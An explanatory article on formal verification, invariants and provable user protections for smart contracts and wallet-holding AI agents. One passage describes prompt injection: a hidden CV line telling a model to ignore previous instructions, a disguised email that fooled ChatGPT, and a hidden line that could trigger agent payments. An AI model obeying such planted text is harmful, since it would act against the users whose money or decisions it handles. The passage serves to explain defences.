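# Formal verification and protocol invariants as protection for users of smart contracts and AI agents

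## What are smart contracts, invariants and user-first behaviour?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, or a model of it, meets a written specification in every case the model allows. Engineers have long applied it to hardware and software that must not fail, and they now also apply it to smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money by their own rules. The conditions they try to prove are usually called invariants. AI agents have begun to choose which smart contracts to call on a person's behalf, and similar conditions can limit what an agent does with that person's money. How much protection these conditions give depends on what they cover.

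### Transactions, contracts and reverts

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together without a central operator. Ethereum, the chain behind most of the examples in this field, runs on thousands of computers. A transaction is an instruction to change the ledger, signed by its sender with a private key, a secret number that controls an account. According to *Transactions*, a page of the Ethereum documentation, a transaction specifies a recipient, an amount, any contract function to call, and a limit on gas, the unit the network uses to measure and charge for computation. If Bob sends Alice 1 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency), the transfer uses 21,000 units of gas. At a price of 200 billionths of an ether per unit, Bob pays another 0.0042 ETH in fees. The transaction waits in a pool until a validator, one of the computers that assemble the ledger's blocks, includes it in a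 block. The block later becomes final, after which only an attack costing many billions of dollars could alter it.

A smart contract is an account that a program controls instead of a person. *Introduction to smart contracts*, from the same documentation, gives the code for a vending machine that starts with 100 cupcakes. Its `purchase` function checks that the buyer has sent at least 1 ETH per cupcake and that enough cupcakes remain, then transfers the number ordered from the machine's stock to the buyer's. Anyone can call the function, but callers can't negotiate its terms or, by default, delete the contract.

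Secureum's *1.10 Transactions* explains that transactions are atomic, meaning all or nothing. If one of a contract's checks fails, or the gas runs out, the transaction reverts, and the network discards all of its effects. This matters because contracts can call other contracts. A single transaction may pass through several of them, and a revert undoes the steps in all of them.

A revert does not undo the fee. *EIP-140*, the proposal for Ethereum's revert instruction (Beregszaszi and Mushegian, 2017), includes a test program that writes a value to storage and then reverts. The storage must be empty afterwards, but the program still uses 20,024 units of gas. Alchemy, a company that makes tools for blockchain developers, explains that after a reverted swap, no token balance has changed but the trader has still paid for the attempt.

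A transaction can revert only while it is running. Once a transfer has completed, nobody has the authority to reverse it. A bank can reverse a payment because it keeps the ledger, but on a blockchain every node has computed the same new balances from the same signed instruction, and the money comes back only if the recipient sends it. (Some contracts include rules that let an administrator freeze balances or replace the code.) Any protection for the user therefore has to act before the transaction completes.

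### An exchange pool, a lender and a price feed

An exchange pool is a contract that holds reserves of two tokens and trades one for the other at a price it computes from those reserves. Uniswap, which pioneered the design, uses the rule x · y = k, where x and y are the amounts of the two tokens and k is their product. Uniswap's *What is an Automated Market Maker?* (2025) gives the example of a pool of 10 ETH and 20,000 USDC, a token meant to stay worth one US dollar. In this pool, k is 200,000 and the price of ether is 2,000 USDC. Leaving fees aside, a buyer who takes out 1 ETH must bring the USDC reserve up to 200,000 ÷ 9, or 22,222.22, and so pays 2,222.22 USDC. The next buyer of 1 ETH would pay 2,777.78 USDC, so the price can change between when a user sees it and when the transaction runs. Uniswap says that no party can pause its core contracts or reverse a trade, so the user cannot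 appeal afterwards.

A lending protocol is a set of contracts that pools deposits and lends them out against collateral. *DeFi Lending* (Chiu and Danisman, 2026), a Bank of Canada staff paper, studies Aave, the largest such protocol, which held about $34 billion in July 2025. Aave's borrowers are anonymous and can't be taken to court, so their collateral must be worth more than the loan. The protocol tracks a "health factor" for each borrower, which is roughly the value of the collateral after a safety discount, divided by the debt. Suppose the discount is 20% and someone borrows 1,280 USDC against 1 ETH worth 2,000 USDC. The health factor is 1,600 ÷ 1,280, or 1.25. If ETH falls to 1,600 USDC, the factor falls to 1. Below 1, outsiders may repay part of the debt and take the corresponding collateral plus a bonus, which is called liquidation. Liquidation protects depositors from losses at the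 borrower's expense. Chiu and Danisman estimate that borrowers' losses, including penalties and missed price recoveries, can reach 10–30% of the liquidated value.

To compute a health factor, the contract needs the price of ether, but it can't look the price up on the web. Every node must get the same result from the same code, and a price fetched from the web might differ from one node to the next. An oracle is a service that collects such data outside the blockchain and writes it to the ledger, where all nodes read the same number. *Oracles*, also from the Ethereum documentation, points out that the contract then depends on whoever supplies the number. If an oracle reports ether at 1,000 USDC when the market price is 2,000, the lending protocol will liquidate the borrower in the example above even though its code runs correctly.

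### Agents with wallets

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions for a person. A wallet is software that keeps a private key and uses it to sign transactions, so an agent with access to a wallet can spend the funds it controls. The documentation for Base, a blockchain developed by the crypto company Coinbase, describes skills that let an agent sign in, send USDC, swap tokens and pay for online services in response to plain requests, such as a request to send someone 10 USDC. The private key stays out of the text that the model reads. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that owners can cap the agent's spending per session and per transaction.

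The sums are still small. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a report for the analytics firm TRM Labs, finds roughly $52.7 million across 198.9 million settlements on three blockchains, or about 26 cents each. Most of the volume on x402, the most widely used payment standard for agents, does not come from agents. The hazards do not depend on the volume, though. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, contrasts blockchain transactions with ordinary requests to a web service. On a blockchain, a mistaken transaction is final, whoever can sign controls the funds, and other traders can watch pending transactions and profit from them without breaking the protocol's rules.

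Agents add another risk, prompt injection, in which someone tries to change what an agent does by placing text where the agent will read it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no internal mechanism for separating instructions from data. A similar hidden line could tell an agent with a wallet to make a payment.

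David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that newer models are better at resisting crude versions, but that attackers now use methods closer to a confidence trick. One 2025 email, disguised as a routine note about a company restructuring, worked on ChatGPT in 50% of tests. Both sources recommend limiting what a deceived agent can do, and David C specifically calls for safeguards that do not rely on a language model. A condition in the code of a contract or wallet is one such safeguard, and its result does not depend on what the agent has read.

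### The forms and uses of an invariant

An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state a system can reach, or at a stated point in every run. The usual notation comes from Hoare logic, a set of rules for reasoning about programs. *Formal verification of smart contracts*, another page of the Ethereum documentation, summarises these rules. The basic statement in Hoare logic, {P} c {Q}, means that if P is true before the program c runs, and c finishes, then Q is true afterwards.

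P is the precondition. For the vending machine, one precondition of `purchase` is that the buyer has sent at least 1 ETH for each cupcake. Q is the postcondition, for instance that the buyer's cupcake balance has risen by exactly the number ordered. An object invariant is a condition on the contract's stored data that must hold between calls, whatever calls came before. For example, the cupcakes belonging to the machine and to all its buyers must add up to the number ever stocked. This condition can fail during a call. Halfway through `purchase`, when the code has lowered the machine's stock but not yet raised the buyer's, the total is briefly too low. Developers often call any of these conditions an "invariant".

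The key condition for the exchange pool is that a swap never lowers the product of the reserves. This product, k, is called a constant, but trading fees that stay in the pool raise it. *The call for invariant-driven development*, from Trail of Bits, a security firm that reviews contracts, recommends writing such conditions down before any code exists, because the same sentence can then serve several purposes.

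Before deployment, an engineer can try to prove that the condition holds for all reserves and trade sizes by turning the code into logical formulas. The engineer can also run a fuzzer, a program that tests the contract with many random inputs and reports any that break the condition. The contract can also check the condition at run time, on every trade. RareSkills' *Breaking Down the Uniswap V2 Swap Function* explains the line that does this in the second version of Uniswap. With the fee left out, the line requires the product of the new balances to be at least the product of the old reserves, or the trade reverts.

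Each use has its own limits. Random testing covers only the inputs it tries. If a function fails only for the inputs 6, 7, 8 and 9, just four of 2²⁵⁶ possible values are bad, and purely random testing would almost never find them (real fuzzers improve the odds by favouring small numbers and constants from the code). A proof covers every input, but it applies only to a model of the contract and to the properties somebody thought to state. A run-time check covers one trade, in the actual state of the ledger at that moment. It costs gas each time, can stop a trade but not repair it, and may itself be coded wrongly. In a review of Uniswap's third version, Trail of Bits found a faulty invariant that could have let an attacker drain any pool. Careful teams combine the methods. For Uniswap's fourth version, the firm tested 100 invariants, some by fuzzing, some by formal methods and some by automated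 analysis of the code.

### What "user-first" can mean

User-first behaviour means that a contract or agent protects and serves the user whose assets are at stake ahead of the operator, other traders or the agent's provider. The phrase has no agreed technical definition, and people may use it to mean quite different promises.

The most modest promise is that nobody takes the user's assets. Stated as a condition, this means that no transaction lowers a user's balance unless that user has authorised it. A liquidation removes a borrower's collateral without a new signature, so "authorised" has to include the terms the borrower accepted with the loan.

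A stronger promise is that the user gets at least what was agreed. *Transactions* gives an example of what a wallet might show before the user signs: "Swap 1000 USDC for at least 0.25 WETH" (WETH is ether in the form of a token). The exchange contract reverts if it would pay out less than 0.25 WETH.

The strongest promise is that the system acts in the user's best interest. In the pool of 10 ETH and 20,000 USDC, 1,000 USDC would buy about 0.476 ETH. If other traders moved the price first and the user received 0.25 ETH, the contract would still have kept the agreement, but the user would have received little more than half the expected amount. The vending machine has a similar problem. Its code requires at least 1 ETH per cupcake and doesn't give change, so if a buyer sends 3 ETH by mistake and gets one cupcake, both checks pass, even though acting in the buyer's best interest would mean returning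 the other 2 ETH.

A programmer can write the promise against theft and the promise of an agreed minimum as conditions, because both can be checked by comparing balances, amounts and signatures that the contract can read. A promise to act in the user's best interest is harder to write this way, because it depends on what the user wanted, what they understood and what else was on offer, none of which the ledger records.

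## How is an invariant proved to hold in every case?

Anyone can call a contract's functions, in any order and any number of times, so an engineer can't test every possible sequence of calls. A proof covers them all by mathematical induction, with each call as one step. If a condition holds at deployment, and no single call can break it, then no sequence of calls can break it.

### Induction over transactions

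Certora's *Invariants*, part of the manual for the security company's prover, describes the two checks needed to prove an invariant. First, the constructor, the code that runs once when the contract goes onto the blockchain, must leave the contract in a state that satisfies the invariant. Second, every function that outsiders can call must finish in a state that satisfies the invariant when it starts from any state that does, whatever the inputs. The first check shows that the invariant holds before any calls, and the second shows that if it holds after n calls, it also holds after n + 1. Together they prove that it holds after any number of calls. A call that reverts leaves the state as it was, so it can't break the invariant.

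*SMTChecker and Formal Verification*, part of the manual for Solidity, the main programming language for Ethereum contracts, gives the example of a contract that stores a robot's position on a grid. The robot starts at (0, 0), and each of the contract's four functions moves it one step diagonally. The invariant is that x + y is always even. The sum starts at 0, and each move changes both x and y by one, so the sum changes by −2, 0 or 2 and stays even. SMTChecker, the prover inside the Solidity compiler, finds this proof automatically. When a developer enters the false claim that the robot can never reach (2, 4), SMTChecker prints four moves that take it there.

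### Strengthening a condition that is true but too weak

The function check starts from any state that satisfies the condition, including states that no real sequence of calls could produce, so a true condition can fail the check. For example, a token might have the condition that Alice's and Bob's balances together never exceed the total supply. Suppose the supply is 100, Alice and Bob hold 10 each, and a third person, Chuck, holds 500. The condition holds because Alice and Bob have only 20 between them. If Chuck then sends Alice 200 tokens, she and Bob have 220, which exceeds the supply. Chuck could never have acquired 500 tokens out of 100, but the condition does not rule that out because it does not mention him. Certora's training slides use this condition to show beginners why the prover rejects it.

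Engineers call such a case a counterexample to induction, and it can arise even when the contract has no bug. The usual remedy is to prove a stronger condition that excludes the impossible states. Here, "all balances add up to the total supply" is enough. A transfer takes from one balance what it adds to another, so the sum stays the same. Since no balance can be negative, the claim about Alice and Bob follows.

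Sometimes the engineer only has to assume the same condition for more accounts. Certora's *Preserved blocks* works through a contract in which no user's debt may exceed the value of that user's collateral. The prover, which checks one account at a time, found a failure. The account had a debt of 1 and collateral of 2, while another user had a debt of 2 and no collateral. The other user transferred their debt to the account, which then owed 3 against collateral of 2. The fix is to assume that the condition also holds for the sender before the call, which rules out a sender whose debt exceeds their collateral.

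This is the ordinary assumption of a proof by induction, so it isn't circular. The proof assumes that the condition holds for every account after n calls, so it may use the condition for two accounts as well as for one. Certora's specification language has a separate command for assuming a condition that the prover has also verified. An unverified assumption, such as "nobody with a large debt ever calls this function", would also remove the failure, but if it is false, it may hide a real bug.

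Software can do some of the strengthening. *Safety Verification of Declarative Smart Contracts* (2022) uses an older method, the Houdini algorithm, which starts with a list of candidate conditions and assumes they all hold. The algorithm removes any candidate that a transaction can break, then checks the rest again. When no transaction can break any of the remaining candidates, together they form an inductive invariant, and no stronger one can be built from the list. The method can't supply a fact missing from the list. SMTChecker also infers invariants automatically. It treats the contract's whole life as a loop in which each pass is one transaction, according to *Fully automated inductive invariants inference for Solidity smart contracts*, a talk at the Ethereum conference Devcon.

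### From code to a formula

To check a function against every possible input, a tool needs a semantics, a precise mathematical account of what each instruction does. The tool uses it to translate the function into a formula that relates the state before the call to the state after it. It then adds the statements that the condition was true before the call and is false afterwards. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula with numbers can be satisfied, looks for values that make the formula and both statements true. Any such values are a counterexample. If the solver shows that none exist, it has proved the step for all inputs.

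Certora's technology white paper (2022) illustrates the two outcomes. The formula x · x > 4 has a solution, such as x = 3, while x · x + 1 < 0 has none, and a solver can prove that without trying every number. The company's prover works on bytecode, the low-level instructions that the compiler produces and the blockchain runs. It translates the bytecode into a simpler intermediate form, analyses how it uses memory, and then generates formulas for several solvers.

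The white paper also describes a bug that such a search can find. A token's transfer function reads the sender's and recipient's balances, then writes back the sender's balance minus the amount, followed by the recipient's balance plus the amount. A tester would normally try this with two different people, but the formula does not require the sender and recipient to be different, so the solver can choose the same account for both. If an account holding 10 tokens sends itself 3, the function writes a balance of 7 and then overwrites it with 13, creating three extra tokens.

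### A worked example: which way to round

An exchange pool holds 100 units of token A and 100 of token B. It charges no fee and must keep the product of its reserves at 10,000 or more. A trader pays in 10 A, which raises the A reserve to 110. To keep the product at 10,000, the pool needs 10,000 ÷ 110, or about 90.91 B, so the payout before rounding is about 9.09 B. The pool can only pay out whole units, so the contract has to round this to 9 or 10.

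Another trader might instead ask for exactly 9 B. That would leave 91 B, so the pool would need 10,000 ÷ 91, or 109.89 A. The exact payment is 9.89 A, which the contract has to round to 9 or 10.

| Trade, starting from 100 A and 100 B | Rounded amount | Product afterwards | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader pays 10 A | receives 9 B | 110 × 91 = 10,010 | holds |
| Trader pays 10 A | receives 10 B | 110 × 90 = 9,900 | fails |
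| Trader asks for 9 B | pays 10 A | 110 × 91 = 10,010 | holds |
| Trader asks for 9 B | pays 9 A | 109 × 91 = 9,919 | fails |

The contract is safe if it rounds payouts down and payments up. A little algebra proves this, which four examples can't do. Let the reserves be x and y, and let the trader pay a and receive b.

When the trader fixes a, the exact payout is ay ÷ (x + a). Rounding it down guarantees that b(x + a) ≤ ay. The new product is

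(x + a)(y − b) = xy + ay − b(x + a) ≥ xy.

When the trader fixes b, which must be less than y, the exact payment is bx ÷ (y − b). Rounding it up guarantees that a(y − b) ≥ bx. The new product is

(x + a)(y − b) = xy − bx + a(y − b) ≥ xy.

So neither kind of trade can lower the product, whatever the reserves or trade size. The product is 100 × 100 = 10,000 at deployment, and it can never fall below that if these are the pool's only functions. Letting depositors withdraw their tokens would lower the product, so a real exchange applies the condition only to trades.

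The mistake is easy to make because Solidity's division drops the fraction. This is correct for the payout, but the payment should be rounded up, and 900 ÷ 91 comes out as 9 unless the programmer adds code to do that. One unit is usually a tiny fraction of a token, but a trader can repeat the trade many times, and in 2025 attackers used a rounding error to drain pools on the exchange Balancer. This invariant protects the depositors, and rounding in their favour costs each trader less than one unit.

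The algebra is short, but it can be hard for a solver because it multiplies unknowns together. Certora's *Approximation* points out that no algorithm can settle every question of this kind, and that the prover may time out. A timeout leaves the engineer with neither a proof nor a counterexample. It often helps to give the solver an intermediate fact, such as b(x + a) ≤ ay, and have it prove the rest.

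### Provers, symbolic execution and proof assistants

Certora's prover and SMTChecker both need little labour once somebody has written the properties. For Certora's prover, an engineer writes them in a separate file, and the company's servers check the bytecode against them. For SMTChecker, the developer adds `assert` statements to the Solidity source and runs the check while compiling. SMTChecker has two engines. The lighter one examines each function separately and ignores loops, so it finds small local bugs quickly but raises many false alarms. The more powerful one covers any number of transactions and supports loops.

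Calls to other contracts are difficult for both provers. *Towards benchmarking of Solidity verification tools* (Bartoletti, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2024) compares them on 323 tasks, each consisting of a contract and a property whose truth the researchers had worked out by hand. In one small example, a contract stores a number that can only be 0 or 1, and a second contract asserts that it is at most 1. The assertion is always true, but both provers reported a possible violation because by default they assume that a called contract might do anything. SMTChecker has an option to trust the called code, but with that option, checking a contract a few lines long took about eight minutes instead of a few seconds.

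SMTChecker can still prove useful properties under this cautious assumption. An example contract in Solidity's manual sets a lock before it calls unknown code, and its other functions can't run while the lock is on. SMTChecker proves that a number stored in the contract can't change during the call, whatever the unknown code does. If the programmer forgets the lock on one function, SMTChecker constructs an attack in which the unknown code calls that function and changes the number.

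The Move Prover does similar work for Move, the language of the Aptos and Sui blockchains. It also proves loops by induction, with one pass of the loop as the step, so it can reject correct code when the condition for the loop is too weak. OtterSec's *The Move Prover* describes an attempt to verify a function that adds two large numbers, each stored as four smaller ones. The prover reported a failure with a loop counter of 3,792 and a carry of 54, neither of which can occur in a real addition. It had given arbitrary values to the variables that the loop changes, and the proof needed an extra condition to limit them, such as the carry always being 0 or 1.

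Symbolic execution runs a function with symbols in place of numbers and follows each path through the code. At every branch it records the condition for taking that path, and a solver then looks for inputs that meet all the recorded conditions. For the earlier function that fails only on the inputs 6 to 9, a symbolic tool reaches the failing path and records that x > 5 and x < 10, and the solver returns a value such as 7. Developers can often reuse their existing tests. Foundry, a common testing toolkit, added symbolic testing as an optional preview in version 1.8.0, and it can save each failure as an ordinary test.

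However, each branch can double the number of paths, and each pass through a loop adds more. The common workaround is to examine only a fixed number of passes, which Schaffranek (2024) demonstrated in *Formally Verifying Loops* with Certora's prover and three symbolic tools, Halmos, hevm and Kontrol. Kontrol builds on KEVM, a formal semantics of the machine that runs Ethereum bytecode, which Park, Zhang and colleagues (2018) had used for an earlier verifier in *A Formal Verification Tool for Ethereum VM Bytecode*. The second part of Runtime Verification's *Formally Verifying Loops* found that only Kontrol, of the four tools, could prove a property of a loop with no fixed limit. Even then, a person had to supply the loop's invariant, a task the company considers one of the hardest in formal verification.

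With a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, a person writes the argument in a formal language, with some automatic help, and the program checks every step. This method can handle unlimited loops, multiplication of unknowns, and theorems about several contracts together. The rounding proof above would need almost no changes. The most laborious step is usually defining the contract language inside the assistant, which has to be done before anyone can prove a theorem about a contract.

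Researchers have done much of that groundwork. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) surveys it, including semantics for Ethereum's bytecode and Rocq proofs about decentralised exchanges. One team used Lean to prove that a program in the contract language Cairo has run correctly if it satisfies a certain set of equations. Cryptocurrency exchanges rely on that system. *Isabelle/Solidity*, which defines Solidity inside Isabelle, gained support for preconditions and postconditions in May 2026. AI systems can now write some of these proofs, which reduces the work involved, but somebody still has to state the theorem.

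### What a completed proof assumes

Certora claims in its white paper that its prover, unlike a human auditor, "never makes reasoning errors". *Prover Approximations*, in Certora's manual, warns that the prover's simplifications can cause it to miss real bugs. Both statements can be true, because the prover can reason correctly about a model of a contract and still reach a wrong conclusion about the contract itself. A user who relies on a proof also relies on at least six assumptions.

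One assumption is that the semantics matches what the machine does. *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (2025) notes that Certora's prover and SMTChecker leave out gas costs. A proof that a user can always withdraw might therefore miss a withdrawal that needs more gas than a transaction can have. Reverts can also hide violations from a prover. Certora's manual describes a contract that stores a list of numbers, with the invariant that every number is 0. Anyone can break the invariant by adding a 2, yet the prover accepts it. Before the call, the new position in the list doesn't exist, so reading it reverts, and the prover discards the case.

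A proof about Solidity source code also assumes that the compiler is correct, because it doesn't cover errors the compiler introduces afterwards. Proofs about bytecode avoid this assumption. Solidity's *All security alert posts* lists three such compiler bugs disclosed between February and July 2026. In the February bug, when a contract cleared both a permanent and a temporary variable of the same type, the compiler could use the instruction for the wrong kind of storage. According to Solidity's release notes, this bug affected versions 0.8.28 to 0.8.33, and only projects that had chosen a non-default way of generating code. A Certora developer has reported several of the compiler's older bugs.

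A loop bound becomes an assumption when the tool ignores runs that exceed it. Certora's *Loop Unrolling* describes a function that counts up to n in a loop and returns n. If the engineer limits the loop to two passes, the prover's default mode reports any run that needs more passes as a violation. Its "optimistic" mode ignores those runs, so it accepts the false claim that the function always returns a number below 5. Engineers use optimistic mode anyway, because the default mode also rejects the true claim that the function returns n.

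A proof may also assume simplified arithmetic. Solidity's *SMTChecker and Formal Verification* explains that SMTChecker represents 256-bit numbers as mathematical integers and assumes that an account's balance cannot overflow, which is harmless in practice. A user's own simplifications are riskier. Certora lets an engineer replace a difficult function with a summary of what it does, and its white paper says that users sometimes don't check that the summary is accurate. If an engineer summarised the pool's division as exact, the model would pay out 9.09 B and keep the product at exactly 10,000. The prover would accept the invariant even if the real contract rounded up.

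Assumptions about called contracts can be wrong even in simple code. *Neuroforger* (Bartoletti and Lipparini, 2026) discusses a bank contract whose withdrawal function reduces the caller's credit and then sends the caller ether. The property to check is that a successful withdrawal leaves every other user's credit unchanged. It is false, even though the function writes only to the caller's entry, because sending ether to a contract runs that contract's code, which can call a second contract that makes a deposit in the bank. The second contract's credit then rises during the first one's withdrawal, although nobody loses money in this case. SMTChecker gave no answer with one solver and the right answer with another, while Certora's prover wrongly reported the property as true. Neither tool provides a certificate that an outsider could use to check a "true" result. In their benchmark, Bartoletti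 and colleagues deduct 16 points for wrongly reporting that a property holds and 8 for wrongly reporting a violation, because a false alarm only makes the user doubt a correct contract.

Finally, a user has to assume that the proof covers the version of the code that is running. An administrator may have replaced the code since the proof, or a contract that it calls may have changed. Repeating a proof after each change takes little work with an automatic prover, but somebody has to do it before the new version handles users' money.

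## Which protections for users can be stated as provable properties?

A prover checks only the properties an engineer gives it, so a proof protects users only against harms that someone has written as a formula. The table below lists seven protections for users of contracts that hold or trade their money. A prime marks a value after a call, so balance(u) is user u's balance before the call and balance′(u) is the balance after it.

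| Protection | Condition |
|---|---|
| Conservation | the sum of balance(u) over all users = supply |
| Solvency | assets ≥ liabilities |
| Authorization | if balance′(u) < balance(u), then u made the call, or had approved the caller to spend at least the difference |
| Minimum output | amount received ≥ minimum the user set |
| Fee cap | price + fees ≤ limit the user set |
| Notice | if terms′ ≠ terms, then current time ≥ time of announcement + delay |
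| Withdrawal | for every user u and every amount n ≤ credit(u), there is a call that u can make that pays u the amount n |

Conservation stops a contract from creating claims out of nothing. The faulty transfer function that turned 10 tokens into 13 breaks this condition, but a thief moving Alice's tokens to his own account does not, because the total stays the same.

Solvency means that the contract could pay everyone it owes. A bank contract that records each customer's credit must hold at least as much ether as the sum of those credits. A lending protocol's assets include loans, whose value depends on their collateral. If ether falls from 2,000 to 1,000 USDC before anyone can liquidate a borrower who owes 1,280 USDC against 1 ETH, the protocol is short by 280 USDC on that loan, although no call to the contract caused the loss. A prover can therefore establish a lender's solvency only under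 some assumption about prices.

The authorization condition protects against theft. It has to allow for approvals, because token owners routinely let an exchange contract spend up to a set amount on their behalf. Because a signature counts as consent, the condition does not protect an owner who is tricked into approving an attacker.

A minimum output and a fee cap protect the terms of a single deal. The cap should cover price and fees together, or a seller could move part of the price into the fee. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the example of a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent and limits its spending to 2,000 euros, including fees. The formula is spent ≤ 2000, and the agent may divide the money between bookings as it likes. On a blockchain, a contract can't use a revert to cap the network's fee, since the network charges for reverted transactions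 too. The gas limit and gas price in the user's transaction set that cap.

Many contracts have an administrator account that can change fees, pause withdrawals or replace the code. A time lock is code that gives users notice of each such change by making it wait for a fixed period after it is announced. The delay gives users time to leave, but this helps little unless they can withdraw their money during it.

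### Safety, liveness and the limits of a monitor

Every condition in the table except withdrawal is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. Any violation shows up after a finite number of steps, and nothing later can undo it. For example, if a balance has fallen without its owner's consent, the contract has broken the authorization condition, even if the thief returns the money.

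A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every request gets a response. No finite run can violate it, because the response might still come. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains that every property of individual runs combines a safety part and a liveness part, which need different proofs. Engineers prove safety with invariants, and they prove liveness by finding a quantity that falls at every step but can't fall forever, such as the number of blocks left before a deadline.

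The distinction also determines what a run-time check can enforce. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule can enforce only safety properties. A monitor has access only to the steps so far, not to future steps or other possible runs, so it must evaluate each run by itself. It can't allow a violation that later steps might correct, because the program might stop first. It must also reject every bad run after finitely many steps. Any rule enforceable under these three restrictions is by definition a safety property.

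A check that reverts a transaction is a monitor of this kind. It can block a trade that pays too little, but it can't make anyone pay. Monitors that can insert actions can enforce somewhat more, but a contract does nothing until somebody calls it. Monitors that can only stop a program also can't enforce some safety properties. For example, "nobody waits more than an hour for access" is a safety property because a 61-minute wait definitely violates it, but a monitor can't prevent that violation by stopping the program as the hour runs out.

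Schneider also points out that forbidding more runs never breaks a safety property. A rule that forbids every run therefore satisfies every safety property. A contract that accepts deposits and then reverts every later call would meet every condition in the table except withdrawal.

### Proving that users can withdraw

Liquidity is the ability to get money out of a contract. *Formal verification of smart contracts* classes it as a liveness property and cites the Parity wallet incident, in which users could not withdraw their assets. *Solvent* (Bartoletti, Ferrando et al., 2024) argues that liveness is the wrong category. A bank could keep a promise that every client will eventually withdraw, yet pay out only after its branch has had a million more visits. If the bank instead had to pay each client before any three actions had taken place, it would have to pay even clients who want to leave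 their money in.

The client wants to be able to get the money at any moment by taking at most three actions. This is a strategic property, meaning that a particular user can reach an outcome by their own choices. Its formula has the form "in every reachable state, for every user, there is a sequence of calls by that user such that...". Solvent, the tool that Bartoletti and colleagues built to check such formulas, uses an SMT solver to search for a reachable state in which some user has no call, or short sequence of calls, that pays out. If no such state exists, the property holds. Otherwise, Solvent prints the transactions that lead to that state.

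One of its examples is a crowdfunding contract. The owner can collect the donations if they reach a target by the deadline. Otherwise, donors can take their money back. The refund function checks that the deadline has passed and that the contract's balance is below the target. Solvent found a way to freeze the money in three steps. Someone deploys the contract with a target of 2, a donor gives 1, and an attacker forces in 1 more using `selfdestruct`, an instruction that sends a contract's remaining ether to any address without calling a function there. The balance is now 2, so refunds revert. The owner can't collect either, because only the donation function can record that the campaign reached its target. The contract is solvent throughout, since it holds 2 and owes 1.

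The fix is to check the campaign's recorded result instead of the balance. Donors can then get refunds, but the attacker's extra ether remains stuck, so Bartoletti and colleagues added a function that sends any surplus to the owner.

Solvent was tested on 107 tasks, with a limit of 400 seconds each. It found a counterexample for all but two of the false properties, usually within seconds. It was less successful at proving the true ones, and often could show only that no sequence of transactions up to a certain length breaks the property. That length was 39 transactions for one property of a betting contract, 7 for refunds in the repaired crowdfunding contract, and 2 for a contract that splits payments, which involves difficult multiplication. Several contracts in the benchmark, including an auction and an escrow, could freeze funds forever.

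*KindHML* (Bartoletti, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026) describes a later tool that uses induction to prove such properties for sequences of any length. The tool answered every task in the paper's benchmark correctly. It found violations in under a second, but took about 11 minutes to prove that customers of a bank contract with two short functions can always withdraw.

Both tools use a simplified version of Solidity without loops or calls between contracts, and both assume that every payment arrives, which can hide failures. Suppose a function pays 1 unit to the owner and then 1 to the caller. In the simplified language, any caller can collect, but in real Solidity the owner might be a contract that refuses the payment, which can make the transaction revert and leave the caller unpaid.

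Bartoletti and Lipparini report that, as of May 2026, no prover outside such restricted academic tools could check liquidity. *Formal Verification of a Token Sale Launchpad* (2025), for example, proves that a token sale calculates refunds correctly and keeps to its cap, but lists the ability to withdraw as a long-term goal. Engineers who already know which call the user should make can try to prove a narrower property with an ordinary prover, such as that `withdraw(n)` never reverts when n is at most the caller's credit. Another option is to build liquidity into the contract language. In *BitMLx* (2025), a language for contracts that span several Bitcoin-style blockchains, every active contract always has at least one move available, so an honest participant who makes each move promptly can end their contracts with no money locked in them.

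### Whether others can interfere

A guarantee that a user can reach an outcome is stronger if it holds whatever other people do in the meantime. One of KindHML's test contracts is a vault in which the owner requests a withdrawal, waits, and then completes it. The holder of a separate recovery key can cancel the request, which can stop a thief who has stolen the owner's key from emptying the vault. KindHML proved that two transactions are always enough to move the whole balance out of an idle vault, but the formula only covers the case where nobody else acts between them. The contract lets the holder of the recovery key cancel every request, so the owner might never receive the money.

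To rule this out, the formula would have to require that the owner can make a first call after which, whatever call anyone else makes next, the owner can make a second call that completes the withdrawal. The vault fails this stronger condition because of the recovery key, which also protects it from thieves. Its designer has to choose between the two protections or add rules about when the recovery key works.

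### Comparing two runs

A relational property compares two or more runs of a system. Trail of Bits gives the example of a lending protocol in which the interest a function computes must never fall as time increases. A prover can check this by calling the function with two different times and comparing the results. Clarkson and Schneider call properties of sets of runs hyperproperties. They show that engineers can prove one useful class of them by treating several copies of a system as a single larger system and finding an invariant for it.

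The order of transactions matters to traders because of front-running, in which someone sees a pending transaction and gets another one in ahead of it. For the bank contract, KindHML proved that a user's deposit has the same effect on the user's credit whether or not somebody else's transaction comes first.

Formal verification confirmed that an attack on a betting contract is possible. A player may collect the pot if a price is above 100, but the oracle that sets the price can lower it just before the player's transaction runs, so that the transaction reverts. The same contract passes a test of whether a player can collect whenever the price is above 100, because in that test nobody else acts first.

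A monitor can't directly enforce a relational property, which compares multiple runs, because it has access to only one. A minimum output is a partial substitute because it limits how much the user can lose from a bad order of trades. Requiring the same result for every order would be too strict for an exchange pool, where each trade changes the price for the next.

### How much can the person who orders trades gain?

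Babel and colleagues (2021), in *Clockwork Finance*, measure the problem by how much money the party that orders transactions can make. On Ethereum, this is the validator that assembles a block (a "miner" when they wrote). It can leave out pending transactions, rearrange them and add its own, but it can't alter other people's transactions, because they are signed. For a player P and a starting state s, the extractable value is

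EV(P, s) = the maximum, over all blocks P could build, of (P's balance after the block − P's balance in s).

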